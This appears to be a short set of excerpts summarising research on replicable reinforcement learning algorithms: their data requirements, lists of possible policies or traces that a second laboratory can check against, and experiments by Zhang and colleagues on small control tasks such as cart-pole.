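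For the strong form, the algorithm works forward one step at a time and uses the same planner to choose how to reach each state. These extra planning problems have gaps of their own, which makes the list longer. Both forms need an amount of data polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the permitted loss of reward and δ is the chance of failure. For ordinary algorithms, the amount of data grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ as δ shrinks.

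A second laboratory can rerun the algorithm with its own random bits and check whether the resulting policy, or the whole trace, is on a published list. This approach does not produce a single recommended policy, and a list of 24 million traces would be hard to publish. A replicable algorithm with a shared seed would give both laboratories the same policy, but each seed might produce a different policy, so the list of possible policies could be exponentially long.

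Zhang and colleagues also put the planner into standard learning programs for three small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and ran each setting 25 times. A larger tolerance made the rewards more consistent between runs but lowered accuracy. In these tests they set the tolerance by hand instead of drawing it at random, and compared rewards, which can be similar even when the policies differ.
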